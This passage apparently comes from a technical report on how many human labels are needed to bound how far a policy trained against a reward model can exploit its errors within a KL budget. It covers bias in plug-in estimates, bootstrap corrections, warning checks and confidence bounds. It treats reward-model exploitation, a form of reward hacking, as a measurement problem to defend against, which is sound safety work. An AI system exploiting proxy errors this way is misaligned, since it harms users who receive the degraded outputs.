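That is impossible. The sample mean averages 2.4, and ψ̂(2) is never less than twice the sample mean, so ψ̂(2) averages at least 4.8. Since ψ(2) is 6.5, the bias is at most 1.7. The formula fails because it assumes that M̂(λ) is usually close to M(λ) and measures the variation with M(4), which comes mostly from losses too large to turn up in practice. The average loss under the corresponding tilted distribution is 60, and the chance of a loss that large is below 1 in 10⁹⁰.

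The bias arises because many samples contain no very large losses. Half of M(2) comes from losses above 4.46, which make up 1.1% of all losses, and 57% of samples of 50 contain none of them. An insurer with such a sample would set the premium too low. Samples with several large losses are less common and may give estimates that are too high.

Estimating the first-order bias from the data, with M̂(2λ) and M̂(λ) in the formula, always gives a correction to ψ̂ of less than 1/2, however large the true bias is. To see this, let xᵢ = exp(λeᵢ). The estimated ratio is then n∑xᵢ²/(∑xᵢ)². Since the xᵢ are positive, ∑xᵢ² is at most (∑xᵢ)², so the estimated ratio is at most n and the estimated correction is less than 1/2 for any sample and any λ. In the insurance example, a sample of 500 gives an estimated ratio of at most 500, when the true ratio is 200 million.

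### Correcting the bias with a bootstrap

The bootstrap is a common way of estimating bias without a formula. It treats the recorded sample as the whole population, draws many new samples of size n from it with replacement, and recomputes the estimate on each. The original estimate minus the average of the recomputed ones estimates the size of the downward bias, and one adds this difference to the original estimate as a correction. Kim and Hardy, in *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, applied bootstrap corrections to simulated value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk, and found that they can improve estimates of conditional value-at-risk.

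An ordinary bootstrap corrects too little of the bias in estimates of ψ(λ) at large λ. The bias arises mainly because samples tend to miss the rare errors that dominate M(λ). The bootstrap resamples from the n observed outputs, so the rarest error it can draw is one that occurred once among them. Resampling therefore measures the effect of missing that error, but not the effect of the original sample missing a rarer and larger one. Averaging the recomputed estimates without adding the gap back is worse than leaving the plug-in estimate uncorrected, because the average is even lower, by Jensen's inequality.

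Sadana, Delage and Georghiou instead draw the new samples from a smooth distribution fitted to the data, so these samples can include losses larger than any in the data. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Fit a distribution Q to the n recorded losses.
2. Draw n losses from Q and compute the plug-in risk, ψ̂(λ)/λ. Repeat this many times.
3. Subtract each of these values from the true risk under Q, and take the median difference as the estimated bias.
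4. Add the estimated bias to the plug-in risk of the original data.

For Q they use a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of normal distributions. If component k has weight wₖ, mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, then M(λ) under Q is the sum of wₖ·exp(λμₖ + λ²σₖ²/2), so the third step can calculate the true risk under Q without simulation. They prove that the corrected estimate converges to the true risk as n grows, provided M is finite up to some point beyond 2λ for both the data and the fitted distributions. The insurance example only just meets this condition at λ = 2, because 2λ is 4 and M is infinite from 4.17 upwards.

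Despite convergence for very large n, the correction's performance on a few thousand labels depends on how one fits the mixture. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. Almost all the data lie in the middle of the distribution, so this method fits the middle well but may get the tail wrong. When Sadana, Delage and Georghiou tried it on 1,000 to 500,000 samples from a known two-part mixture, the correction was still too small.

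They therefore propose two other ways to fit the mixture. Entropic risk matching divides the data into bins, computes the plug-in risk in each, and adjusts the mixture until samples of the same size drawn from it produce a similar spread of risks. The aim is a mixture whose samples have the same bias as the data, even if it describes the data less well in other respects.

The other method, based on extreme values, takes the largest loss in each bin and finds the normal distribution whose largest values, in samples the size of a bin, match these losses best. The mixture gives half its weight to this distribution and half to a single point, placed so that the mixture has the same mean as the data. On the two-part mixture, the correction from risk matching shrank with n at about the same rate as the true bias, while the correction from extreme values shrank more slowly and tended to overestimate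 the risk.

In another test they compared three projects with losses of 0.4ξ, 0.6ξ and 0.8ξ, where ξ has a mean of −18.6 and a standard deviation of 2.9. A negative loss is a gain, so the third project has the highest average gain, but it also has the widest tail. With λ = 3 and 10,000 samples, most established estimators, including the plug-in estimate and the ordinary bootstrap, greatly underestimated the risk of the second and third projects. Ranking by those estimates would favour the third project, although the first has the lowest risk. Risk matching removed much of the bias and the extreme-value method overestimated the risk, but both ranked the first project best.

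A developer who computes B̂(D) for several reward models and keeps the one with the lowest value runs the same risk, because the comparison favours reward models whose large errors happen to be missing from the sample.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, one of the established estimators, was too high on average in this test but fell below the true risk in more than three-quarters of the samples. A few very large estimates raised the average. Removing the average bias therefore does not make an estimate safe, because a developer has only one sample and the estimate may still be too low in most samples. M̂(λ) itself is exactly unbiased, but when rare errors dominate M(λ), it is too low in most samples and far too high in a few.

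The bootstrap correction applies to ψ̂(λ) at one value of λ. To correct the exploitation bound, a developer could apply it to the whole calculation by computing B̂(D), including the search over λ, on each sample from Q and comparing it with the true B(D) under Q. The result still depends on how Q models errors larger than any in the data.

### Beyond ln n nats, the estimate is the largest error seen

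The plug-in estimate also has an upper limit that no choice of λ can avoid. Applied to the recorded sample, the theorem of Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler shows that B̂(D) is the largest mean error that any reweighting of the n labelled outputs can reach within D nats of equal weights. If the new weights are q₁, …, qₙ, the KL divergence from equal weights is

the sum of qᵢ·ln(n·qᵢ) = ln n + the sum of qᵢ·ln qᵢ.

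Each qᵢ is at most 1, so the second term is never positive. The divergence therefore never exceeds ln n, and it reaches ln n only when one output has all the weight. If D is at least ln n, every reweighting is within the budget, including the one that puts all the weight on the worst output. B̂(D) is then the largest error in the sample.

The same result follows directly from the formula. The sum inside ψ̂(λ) is at least as large as its largest term, exp(λm), so ψ̂(λ) ≥ λm − ln n. Hence

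(D + ψ̂(λ))/λ ≥ m + (D − ln n)/λ,

which is at least m when D ≥ ln n. As λ grows, the left-hand side approaches m, so m is the limiting minimum. In a computer search, the best λ is then always at the top of the grid, however far the grid extends.

In the ten-summary example, the limit is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so the plug-in bound is 5 points for any budget of at least that size. Each tenfold increase in labels raises the limit by only 2.3 nats, so it is 6.9 nats with 1,000 labels and 9.2 with 10,000. If k outputs share the largest error, the estimate stops growing sooner, at ln(n/k). Such ties are common with right-or-wrong labels, where hundreds of answers may have the same error of 1.

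Rohwer and colleagues describe the same effect. As λ grows, the largest term dominates the sum, and ψ̂(λ) approaches a straight line whose slope is the largest sampled value. If the errors have a maximum and the sample has reached it, the true ψ(λ) also approaches a line with that slope. If the errors have no maximum, the line is an artefact of the sample, and a new sample would give a different slope. The λ at which the largest term starts to dominate depends on n and on the tail of the error distribution.

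The largest of 10,000 standard normal errors is 3.85 on average. At a budget of 9.2 nats the true bound is 4.3, so the plug-in bound is somewhat too low. The true bound rises to 5 at 12.5 nats and 14 at 100 nats, but the plug-in bound stays at about 3.9.

Even when the budget D is below ln n nats, the plug-in bound cannot exceed the largest error in the sample, because (D + ψ̂(λ))/λ approaches that error as λ grows, whatever the value of D. An estimate at a budget well below ln n may therefore look stable and still be badly wrong.

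### An error of 20 points in one output in 100,000

Suppose the summarizer's errors follow a standard normal distribution, except that one summary in 100,000 accuses a real person of an invented crime and has an error of 20 points. The moment-generating function is then almost exactly

M(λ) = exp(λ²/2) + 0.00001·exp(20λ).

At a budget of 2 nats, (2 + ψ(λ))/λ is smallest at λ ≈ 0.52, which gives a true bound of 4.6 points. The worst policy within the budget produces the accusation about 21% of the time. Without the accusations, the bound would be 2 points.

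Suppose the developer correctly labels 10,000 summaries, each of a different article. The chance that none of them contains the accusation is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If none does, the sample looks normally distributed, and the plug-in bound is about 2.0. The bound would typically vary by only 0.04 points between such samples, so it also looks precise. The first-order bias correction adds only about 0.001 points. A Gaussian mixture fitted to these labels would not include the 20-point error either, so a bootstrap from it could not restore the missing 2.6 points.

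About 9% of samples contain exactly one accusation. Its share of the sample is one in 10,000, ten times its true frequency, and the plug-in bound is 5.8 points. A developer therefore sees about 2.0 or 5.8 (or slightly more than 5.8, in the rare samples with two or more accusations), and almost never a value close to 4.6. The average over all samples is about 2.4, which no typical sample gives either.

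The gap depends strongly on the budget. At 0.5 nats, the true bound is 1.5 points, and a sample without the accusation gives about 1.0. At 8 nats, the plug-in bound from such a sample is usually below 4, but the true bound is 15 because the worst policy produces the accusation most of the time. Checking the budget against the limit of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, would not reveal this error, since 8 is below the limit.

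If the trained summarizer averages 9 points from the reward model and stays within 2 nats, the developer with the typical sample would conclude that its summaries are worth at least 7 points on average. The true guarantee is only 4.4 points, but the developer cannot use those 10,000 labels to tell this reference policy from one that never makes the accusation.

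## How many labels a KL budget needs, and the signs of too few

A larger KL budget requires an estimate of ψ(λ) at a larger λ, where rarer errors dominate M(λ). The sample has to contain some of those errors, so every budget needs a minimum number of labels. A policy that produces only the worst exp(−D) share of the reference policy's outputs uses a budget of exactly D nats. Those outputs turn up once in exp(D) draws on average, so a developer needs roughly exp(D) labels to see one of them, or about 7 labels at 2 nats and 22,000 at 10 nats.

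The true requirement can be far higher. When one summary in 100,000 accused somebody of an invented crime, and the proxy error on such summaries was 20 points, 10,000 labels were too few even for a KL budget of 2 nats.

### The largest λ that a sample can support

Once the largest error m dominates the sample, ψ̂(λ) turns into a straight line, which Rohwer and colleagues call the linearization effect. They place its onset at the critical value λc, where the error that contributes most to M(λ) equals the typical largest error in the sample. An error of x contributes in proportion to exp(λx) times its probability density p(x), so the largest contribution comes from the x that maximizes λx + ln p(x). The typical largest error is the level that one output in n exceeds. It stays fixed as λ grows, while the error that contributes most increases. Beyond λc, the errors that contribute most to M(λ)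 are therefore usually missing from the sample.

For a standard normal distribution, ln p(x) is −x²/2 plus a constant, so the dominant error is x = λ. One output in n exceeds roughly √(2 ln n). Hence

λc = √(2 ln n).

Rohwer and colleagues give √(ln n), which has the right growth rate but omits a factor of √2. The figures below use √(2 ln n). *Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model* (Molchanov and Panov, 2018) confirms this factor for a physical model that leads to the same sum of exponentials. As n grows, M̂(λ)/M(λ) tends to 1 if λ stays a fixed fraction below √(2 ln n), and to 1/2 if λ equals √(2 ln n). The limit is 1/2 because the tilted distribution is then centred on the typical largest error, so half of M(λ) comes from errors larger than that.

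These results hold for very large n, and √(2 ln n) is optimistic for samples of ordinary size. With 1,000 labels, √(2 ln n) is 3.7, but the level exceeded by one output in 1,000 is 3.1.

Suárez, Silbey and Oppenheim (2011), in *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences*, give a formula for the average of ψ̂(λ) beyond the critical point λc when the errors are Gaussian. In this report's notation, and ignoring finite-sample corrections, the formula is λ√(2 ln n) − ln n. This line is tangent to the true curve λ²/2 at λc, so the estimate leaves the true curve smoothly and the developer sees no jump or kink.

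The same comparison of the dominant error with the typical largest error works for other tails.

| Upper tail of the errors | λc with n labels | Change from 1,000 to 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | √(2 ln n) | 3.7 to 5.3 |
| Share above x falls like exp(−x^ρ/ρ), with ρ above 1 | (ρ ln n)^(1 − 1/ρ) | 2.2 to 2.7 for ρ = 1.5 |
| Exponential, share above x is exp(−x) | 1 | None |
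| Ceiling, with a density that falls to zero there like (distance)^β | Proportional to n^(1/(β + 1)) | About 32 times larger for β = 1 |
| Ceiling that a fixed share of outputs reach | No limit | None |
| Power law | 0 | None |

Rohwer and colleagues call the tails in the second row stretched exponential. Setting ρ = 2 gives the normal result, and ρ = 1 gives the exponential one. When ρ is below 1, the errors are heavy-tailed, so λc is zero.

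For exponential errors, more labels improve the estimate only below λ = 1, because M(λ) is infinite from there on. For power-law errors, M(λ) is infinite at every λ above 0, yet ψ̂(λ) is always finite. Suppose the share of errors above x is 1/x³. The largest error, m, is typically about 10 points with 1,000 labels and 100 with a million. Since ψ̂(1) is at least m − ln n, it is then at least 3.1 in the smaller sample and 86 in the larger one. *Convergence to the asymptotic large deviation limit* (Debiossac, Kiesel and Lutz, 2023) similarly warns, for measurements of a levitated nanoparticle, that data can yield an estimate at values of λ where the true function does not exist.

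### Where the usual error bars work

Rohwer and colleagues divide the values of λ into three ranges.

- **Up to λc/2:** M̂(λ) converges to M(λ) and has an approximately normal distribution around it. The standard error of ψ̂(λ) is then √((M̂(2λ)/M̂(λ)² − 1)/n).
- **From λc/2 to λc:** M̂(λ) still converges, but its distribution is not normal and this formula no longer gives valid error bars.
- **Above λc:** M̂(λ) does not converge, and no error bar is meaningful.

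The first range ends at λc/2 because the standard error at λ depends on M(2λ), so the sample has to support an estimate at 2λ. In the middle range, Rohwer and colleagues suggest splitting the sample into groups, computing ψ̂(λ) in each, and taking the standard error from the spread across groups. Splitting also increases the downward bias, so a developer could use the groups only for the standard error.

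In a test of these ranges on 1,000 simulated standard normal values, repeated 200 times, ψ̂(λ) matched the true λ²/2 within its error bars up to √(ln 1,000), or 2.6, and clearly departed from it above that. This result is expected from a small sample, so it is not evidence for the formula without the constant. At λ = 2.6, about a third of M(λ) already comes from errors above 3.1.

With 1,000 exponential values and 200 repetitions, the error bars were narrower than the plotted line below λ = 1/2, then grew sharply up to λ = 1, where M(λ) becomes infinite. The third test used only 20 values, each equal to 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and the estimate was accurate at every λ. The slope at large λ is correct once the sample contains a 1, and a sample of 20 almost always does. A maximum value makes estimation easy only when the sample includes it. If the probability of a 1 were 0.001,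 37% of samples of 1,000 would contain no 1, and ψ̂(λ) would be zero everywhere for those samples.

### From λ to a KL budget

For Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the budget's λ is √(2D)/σ and the critical λ is √(2 ln n)/σ. Comparing the two cancels σ, so the required number of labels depends only on D.

M̂(λ) converges if √(2D) is below √(2 ln n), so n must exceed exp(D). Its relative variance is (exp(2D) − 1)/n, so a relative standard error of 100% requires about exp(2D) labels, and 10% requires a hundred times as many. Normal-approximation error bars require √(2D) to be below half of √(2 ln n), so n must exceed exp(4D).

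| KL budget D (nats) | Labels for convergence, exp(D) | Labels for a relative standard error of about 100%, exp(2D) | Labels for normal error bars, exp(4D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 55 |
| 2 | 7 | 55 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 148 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Using √(ln n) instead of √(2 ln n) would square the figures for convergence and for normal error bars. These are counts of independent labels. If the sample includes several responses to each prompt, more labels are needed because of the design effect.

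The first column of label counts is much too small in practice. With exp(D) labels, the budget equals ln n, the point at which the plug-in bound becomes the largest error in the sample. At 5 nats and 148 labels, the largest error averages 2.6 points, compared with a true bound of 3.16. About 76% of M(λ) comes from the 1 in 148 outputs with the largest errors.

With 22,000 labels, the corresponding share is 23%. Losing all of it would lower ψ̂(λ) by 0.26 nats, but the bound would fall by only 0.08 points because it divides ψ̂(λ) by λ. So exp(2D) labels can give a usable bound for Gaussian errors even though M̂(λ) is still quite inaccurate.

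*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that conditions of this kind give either a minimum sample size for a given divergence or a maximum divergence for a given sample size. For a developer with 10,000 labels, they limit the budget to 9.2 nats for convergence, 4.6 for a relative standard error of about 100%, and 2.3 for normal error bars. Reducing the budget may be much cheaper than collecting labels, because each additional nat multiplies the labels needed for normal error bars by 55.

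Error bars need even more labels when the tails are fatter. For tails that fall like exp(−x^ρ/ρ), *Operational risk modeled analytically II* (2015) gives the approximation ψ(λ) ≈ λ^ρ′/ρ′ at large λ, where 1/ρ + 1/ρ′ = 1. Halving λ therefore divides the corresponding KL divergence by 2^ρ′, and normal error bars need about exp(2^ρ′·D) labels. When ρ is 1.5, ρ′ is 3 and the requirement is about exp(8D), which at D = 2 nats is 8.9 million labels, compared with 3,000 for Gaussian errors.

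For exponential errors, any KL budget above 0.31 nats requires a λ above 1/2, where M(2λ) is infinite. M̂(λ) still converges as labels are added, but its variance is infinite for any number of labels.

### The same exponent in importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates averages under a target distribution using samples from another distribution. Each sample is weighted by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the distribution it came from. If the samples come from the reference policy and the target is the tilted distribution, an output with error e has weight w = exp(λe)/M(λ). The average weight in the sample is then M̂(λ)/M(λ), so results on when importance sampling works also show when M̂(λ) is a good estimate of M(λ).

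Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the method needs roughly exp(L) samples, where L is the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. For the tilted distribution,

L = λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ).

This expression equals D at the best λ, so the exp(D) rule does not require Gaussian errors, provided that M is finite a little beyond that λ.

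The number of labels needed can differ from e^L by a very large factor, however. The log-weight of an output drawn from the tilted distribution has mean L and standard deviation λ√ψ″(λ). Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the estimate is accurate if ln n is several standard deviations above L and fails if it is several below. For Gaussian errors the standard deviation is √(2D), or 3.2 nats at a budget of 5 nats, so raising ln n by one standard deviation takes 24 times as many labels.

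In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) consider a sequence of increasingly hard problems, each with its own sample size n. They prove that the ratio of estimate to truth tends to 1 if and only if w/n tends to zero in probability, where w is the weight of an output drawn from the target distribution. They study estimates of small probabilities, but their proof uses only the fact that the weights are non-negative and average one, so it also covers M̂(λ). In practice, n has to be much larger than nearly all the weights that the tilted distribution produces. Exceeding exp(D) is not enough, because exp(D) reflects only the average log-weight.

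This explains why 10,000 labels were not enough for the invented crime. At a budget of 2 nats, the accusation appears in 21% of summaries from the tilted distribution but only one in 100,000 from the reference policy, so summaries containing it have a weight of about 21,000. Their log-weight is about 10, while the rest average about −0.1. The mean log-weight under the tilted distribution is 2, which corresponds to e² ≈ 7 labels, but the condition requires n to be far above 21,000.

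Exponential errors also have widely spread log-weights. Suppose the KL budget is 5 nats, and a developer wants enough labels, n, that 90% of M(λ) comes from errors below the level that one output in n exceeds. That takes about 230,000 labels if the errors are Gaussian and about 120 million if they are exponential.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also argue that the variance is a poor guide to the required sample size. One of their examples amounts to an error equal to the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, with λ = 0.85, so that the tilted coin lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which suggests about 3,700 samples, but the variance formula suggests 2.8 million. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* notes that the mean squared error can be infinite while the mean absolute error is moderate. This happens with exponential errors when λ is between 1/2 and 1.

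### The same problem in free-energy measurements

Physicists have faced this difficulty since they began to use Jarzynski's equality, which relates the work done on a system to its free energy, the thermodynamic quantity that determines how much work a change requires at minimum. An experimenter might pull a folded RNA molecule open many times and record the work W for each pull. With energies measured in units of the thermal energy, the equality is

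average of exp(−W) = exp(−ΔF),

where ΔF is the free-energy difference between the initial and final states. If the error e is replaced by −W and λ is 1, the left-hand side is M(1), and −ΔF is ψ(1). Experimenters estimate it with the same plug-in formula. Pulls that need unusually little work dominate the average, just as unusually large errors dominate M(λ).

Jarzynski, in *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values*, distinguishes the typical runs of an experiment from the dominant runs, which contribute most of the average. The dominant runs look like typical runs of the reverse experiment (letting a molecule refold, for instance) played backwards. The number of runs needed is about exp(L), where L is the KL divergence of the reverse process from the forward one. The reverse process thus corresponds to the tilted distribution.

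In one of Jarzynski's examples, a fast piston compresses a gas into half its volume. The dominant runs are those in which every particle starts in the half that the piston never enters. With 20 particles, that happens about once in a million runs. The reverse process, fast expansion, converges even more slowly, because half the particles would have to start at far above their normal speed. The required number of runs therefore depends on the direction of the divergence. For proxy error, the relevant divergence is that of the tilted distribution from the reference policy, the same direction as the KL budget.

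The problem is common in real measurements. Aspas-Caceres, Rico-Pasto and colleagues (2022), in *Folding Free Energy Determination of an RNA Three-Way Junction Using Fluctuation Theorems*, note that the more energy each pull wastes, the more pulls an accurate estimate needs. *On the NS-DSSB unidirectional estimates in the SAMPL6 SAMPLing challenge* reports binding simulations that used 50 work values in each direction. The plug-in estimates were consistently biased compared with an estimate that combined both directions, because 50 values were unlikely to include the low-work runs. A developer with labels only from the reference policy can't make this comparison to detect the bias.

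### Signs that a sample is too small

Without a second source of data, developers have to look for warning signs in the sample itself. Five checks are common, and each should use the λ that minimizes the plug-in bound for the KL budget.

**The share of the largest term.** This is the largest exp(λeᵢ) divided by the sum of them all. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose averaging this share over repeated samples and trusting the estimate once the average falls below a threshold such as 1%. They proved that the average share must be small if the estimate has converged, but a small average share guarantees convergence only under some conditions. In their counterexample, the sampling distribution is uniform over N items and the target distribution puts about half its probability on one of them. A large sample that is still much smaller than N will usually miss that item. All the terms are then equal,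 so the share is tiny even though the estimate is only about half the true value. In the earlier sample of ten summaries, where the largest error was 5 points, the share was 67%, which is a clear warning.

The **effective sample size** is (∑xᵢ)²/∑xᵢ², where xᵢ = exp(λeᵢ). It equals n if all the terms are the same and is close to 1 if a single term dominates. The ten summaries have an effective sample size of 2.1. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes its connection to the χ²-divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. In a large sample, the effective sample size is roughly n·M(λ)²/M(2λ), which is n·exp(−2D) for Gaussian errors. But a sample that is too small to estimate M(2λ) usually underestimates it, which makes the effective sample size too high.

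The standard error has the same defect. Its formula uses the ratio M̂(2λ)/M̂(λ)², which can never exceed n, so the computed standard error of ψ̂(λ) is always below 1 nat, even when the estimate is wrong by 10 nats. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove more generally that for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance, however hard the problem is. Their bound on that sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, but the coin example shows the fault at realistic sizes. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from one sample to a million, including at sizes where the estimate was badly wrong.

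**A nearly straight ψ̂** can be a sign of too few labels. The slope of ψ̂(λ) is the weighted mean error. If it is close to the largest error in the sample, the curve is nearly straight and the bound is little more than that one error. This check can give a false positive when many errors equal the maximum possible value, as with right-or-wrong labels, because the true curve is then nearly straight too.

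**Disagreement between parts of the sample.** One check is to split the labels into groups, at random by prompt, and compute the weighted mean error in each. Rohwer and colleagues found that the standard error of this mean across groups rises steeply as λ approaches λc, so the λ at which it peaks estimates λc without knowledge of the distribution. Debiossac and colleagues applied the method to 5 million stretches of the nanoparticle's motion, in 1,000 groups. The peaks matched the theoretical limits for the work done on the particle. The usable range was narrower for the heat, because rare, large changes in the particle's energy gave the heat a fatter tail.

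Few developers have 5 million labels. With 10,000 labels in ten groups, the peak estimates λc for a sample of 1,000, which is lower than λc for the full sample and therefore conservative. Ten groups give only a rough estimate of the spread. If an error is missing from every group, the groups will still agree with one another.

**Growth with the number of labels.** One can check whether the bound levels off by computing it on random subsets of the labels and averaging over many subsets of each size. Suárez and colleagues note that the average of ψ̂(λ) can only rise as the sample grows. For standard normal errors and a budget of 10 nats, the average bound is 2.5 points with 100 labels, 3.2 with 1,000 and 3.9 with 10,000, still climbing towards the true value of 4.5. A rising bound is a sign of too few labels, but a level one is weaker evidence that there are enough, because it may rise again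 once the sample is large enough to include a rarer error.

Most of these checks do not detect the invented crime. The table shows typical results for a sample of 10,000 summaries that does not contain the accusation.

| | Budget of 0.5 nats | Budget of 2 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest term | 0.3% | 3% |
| Effective sample size | 3,700 | 350 |
| Computed standard error of the bound (points) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
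| Plug-in bound (points) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| True bound (points) | 1.5 | 4.6 |

At 2 nats, the largest term would fail a strict 1% threshold, but only because of the ordinary normal errors. The figure would be the same if the reference policy never made an accusation. At 0.5 nats, the bound is too low by a third, but nothing looks wrong. Splitting the sample into ten groups would not help either, because at 2 nats the groups' bounds would typically differ by about 0.1 points, and the average bound would barely change between 1,000 labels and 10,000.

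A better formula would not fix this, since all five checks use only the errors in the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that any check that relies on an importance-sampling estimate, including an estimate of the KL divergence, will have similar problems. The checks are therefore useful for rejecting an estimate. If the largest term makes up half the sum, or the bound rises with every doubling of the sample, the developer needs more labels or a smaller budget. If all five checks pass, the sample is large enough for the errors it contains, but the developer still has no evidence about errors too rare to have appeared in it.

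## Upper confidence bounds and the assumption each one needs

The plug-in bound is too low in most samples, so a developer cannot offer it as a guarantee. A guarantee needs an upper confidence bound, which is a number U(λ), computed from the labelled errors, that is at least ψ(λ) in, say, 95% of samples. The permitted failure rate, here 5%, is δ. Replacing ψ(λ) with U(λ) in (D + ψ(λ))/λ gives an upper limit on B(D).

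Any such rule must assume something about the errors a sample may have missed. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) cites Bahadur and Savage's 1956 proof of this for means in general and notes that a limit on one side of the data is enough to avoid the problem. Since exp(λe) is never negative, the developer can use labels alone to establish a lower bound on M(λ), and so show that a KL budget is unsafe. To show that a budget is safe, the developer needs an upper limit, such as an error ceiling b, or an assumption about the shape of the tail.

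### A known ceiling and a single λ

If no error can exceed b, then exp(λe) lies between 0 and exp(λb), and the standard bounds for the mean of a bounded variable apply. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest. For n independent labels,

M(λ) ≤ M̂(λ) + exp(λb)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0122, so the bound adds 1.2% of the largest value that exp(λe) can take. That value grows exponentially with λ. For standard normal errors at 2 nats, the best λ is 2 and M(2) is 7.4, but if b is 10 points, the bound adds about 6 million. The developer therefore has to use a much smaller λ, which makes D/λ larger. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) finds similar growth when estimating ψ(λ)/λ for a planning program whose returns lie between −R and R. The constants in its analysis grow like exp(2λR).

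Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible variance. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, uses the sample variance V of exp(λe) instead:

M(λ) ≤ M̂(λ) + √(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·exp(λb)·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The ceiling now appears only in the last term, which shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. With 10,000 labels, that term is 0.086% of exp(λb), a fourteenth of what Hoeffding's bound adds. The middle term is small if the sample contains no very large errors.

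### Choosing λ after seeing the data

Both inequalities hold with 95% confidence for a single λ that the developer fixes in advance. The exploitation bound, however, uses whichever λ makes it lowest. If the developer computes a 95% bound at many values of λ and keeps the lowest, that bound can fail in more than 5% of samples.

One remedy is to fix a grid of K values of λ before looking at the labels and allow each bound a failure rate of δ/K. The chance that any of the K bounds fails is then at most δ, so the developer may keep the lowest. This changes ln(1/δ) to ln(K/δ), an increase from about 3 to about 6 when K = 20 and δ = 0.05. Doubling this logarithm has the same effect as halving the number of labels, so the developer could equally well use half the labels to choose λ and the other half to compute a bound at that λ alone.

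The guarantee still holds if the grid skips some values of λ, because the developer never uses the skipped values. Skipping them can only make the bound slightly higher than necessary. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) gives a limit on this excess for variables between −H and H, for which M changes by at most a factor of exp(sH) when λ changes by s. In the worked example below, a grid of 20 values from 0.1 to 1, each 13% above the last, raises the bound by less than 0.1 points.

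### A band around the whole distribution

The grid is unnecessary if the developer bounds the distribution of the errors instead of the average of one function of them. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality does this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of errors above x exceeds the sample share by at most

u = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

at every x simultaneously. For 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, u is 1.2%. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, use the two-sided version, which would raise u to 1.4%, but an upper bound on M(λ) needs only one side.

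The worst distribution inside this band is easy to construct. Take the share u of the sample with the smallest errors and move it to the ceiling b. This gives

M(λ) ≤ u·exp(λb) + (1/n) × (sum of exp(λeᵢ) over the errors that remain).

If the DKW inequality holds for the sample, this bound holds for every λ, because the worst distribution is the same for each. The developer can therefore search over λ freely. Anderson introduced this way of bounding a mean in 1969.

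The share u equals the square root in Hoeffding's inequality, so the band gives Hoeffding's bound minus the contribution of the errors it moves. The result is always slightly lower than Hoeffding's bound and needs no correction for the choice of λ. A developer who knows a ceiling therefore has no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality here.

The DKW band is equally wide everywhere, so it is wider than necessary in the upper tail. If more than 1.2% of outputs had errors above the largest one recorded, a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly have included some of them. If a share w of outputs has errors above some level, the chance that n labels all miss them is (1 − w)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives w ≈ 3/n, so with 10,000 labels we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of outputs have errors above the sample maximum.

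Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, build a bound for the entropic value-at-risk from this fact alone. They studied the safety of robots, and wanted a method that worked for many measures of risk. For the exploitation bound, it amounts to

M(λ) ≤ (1 − w)·exp(λm) + w·exp(λb),

where m is the largest recorded error. This again holds for every λ at once. It ignores everything in the sample except the maximum, however, so the resulting limit on B(D) can never be below m.

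The developer can get a better band by combining the two ideas and allowing a 2.5% failure rate for each. Then at most 3.7/n of outputs lie above m, and the DKW share u is 1.36% for 10,000 labels. The worst distribution has 0.037% of its mass at b and the other 1.32% that the band allows at m, where it raises the bound much less. Applying the same reasoning to the second-largest error, the third-largest and so on would tighten the band further below m, but would put a slightly larger share at b.

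These shares also limit the budgets for which a bound is informative. If a share u is at b, then ψ's upper bound is at least λb − ln(1/u), and the limit on B(D) is at least b + (D − ln(1/u))/λ. Once D reaches ln(1/u), the best available limit is b, which the developer knew before labelling anything. With 10,000 labels, this happens at 4.4 nats for the DKW band and 7.9 nats for the two-part band. An informative bound at budget D requires at least 1.5·exp(2D) labels with the DKW band and 3.7·exp(D) with the two-part band. At 8 nats, that is 13 million labels compared with 11,000.

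### Betting and Gaffke's bound

Statisticians have recently found much sharper bounds for the mean of a bounded variable. Dividing exp(λe) by its upper bound, exp(λb), gives X = exp(λ(e − b)), which lies between 0 and 1, so these sharper bounds can be used on the mean of X.

In the betting approach, the developer tests a candidate value c for the mean of X by imagining a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that each X will be below c. A bet of size ℓ multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + ℓ(c − X). The gambler may base ℓ on earlier results but cannot risk a debt, so ℓ is at most 1/(1 − c). If the true mean is c or more, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of finishing with at least 20 units is at most 5% by Markov's inequality. The developer rejects every c for which the gambler finishes with at least 20 units, and the lowest rejected value is the upper bound. *STaR-Bets*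 (2025) states that a better betting strategy gives a tighter interval.

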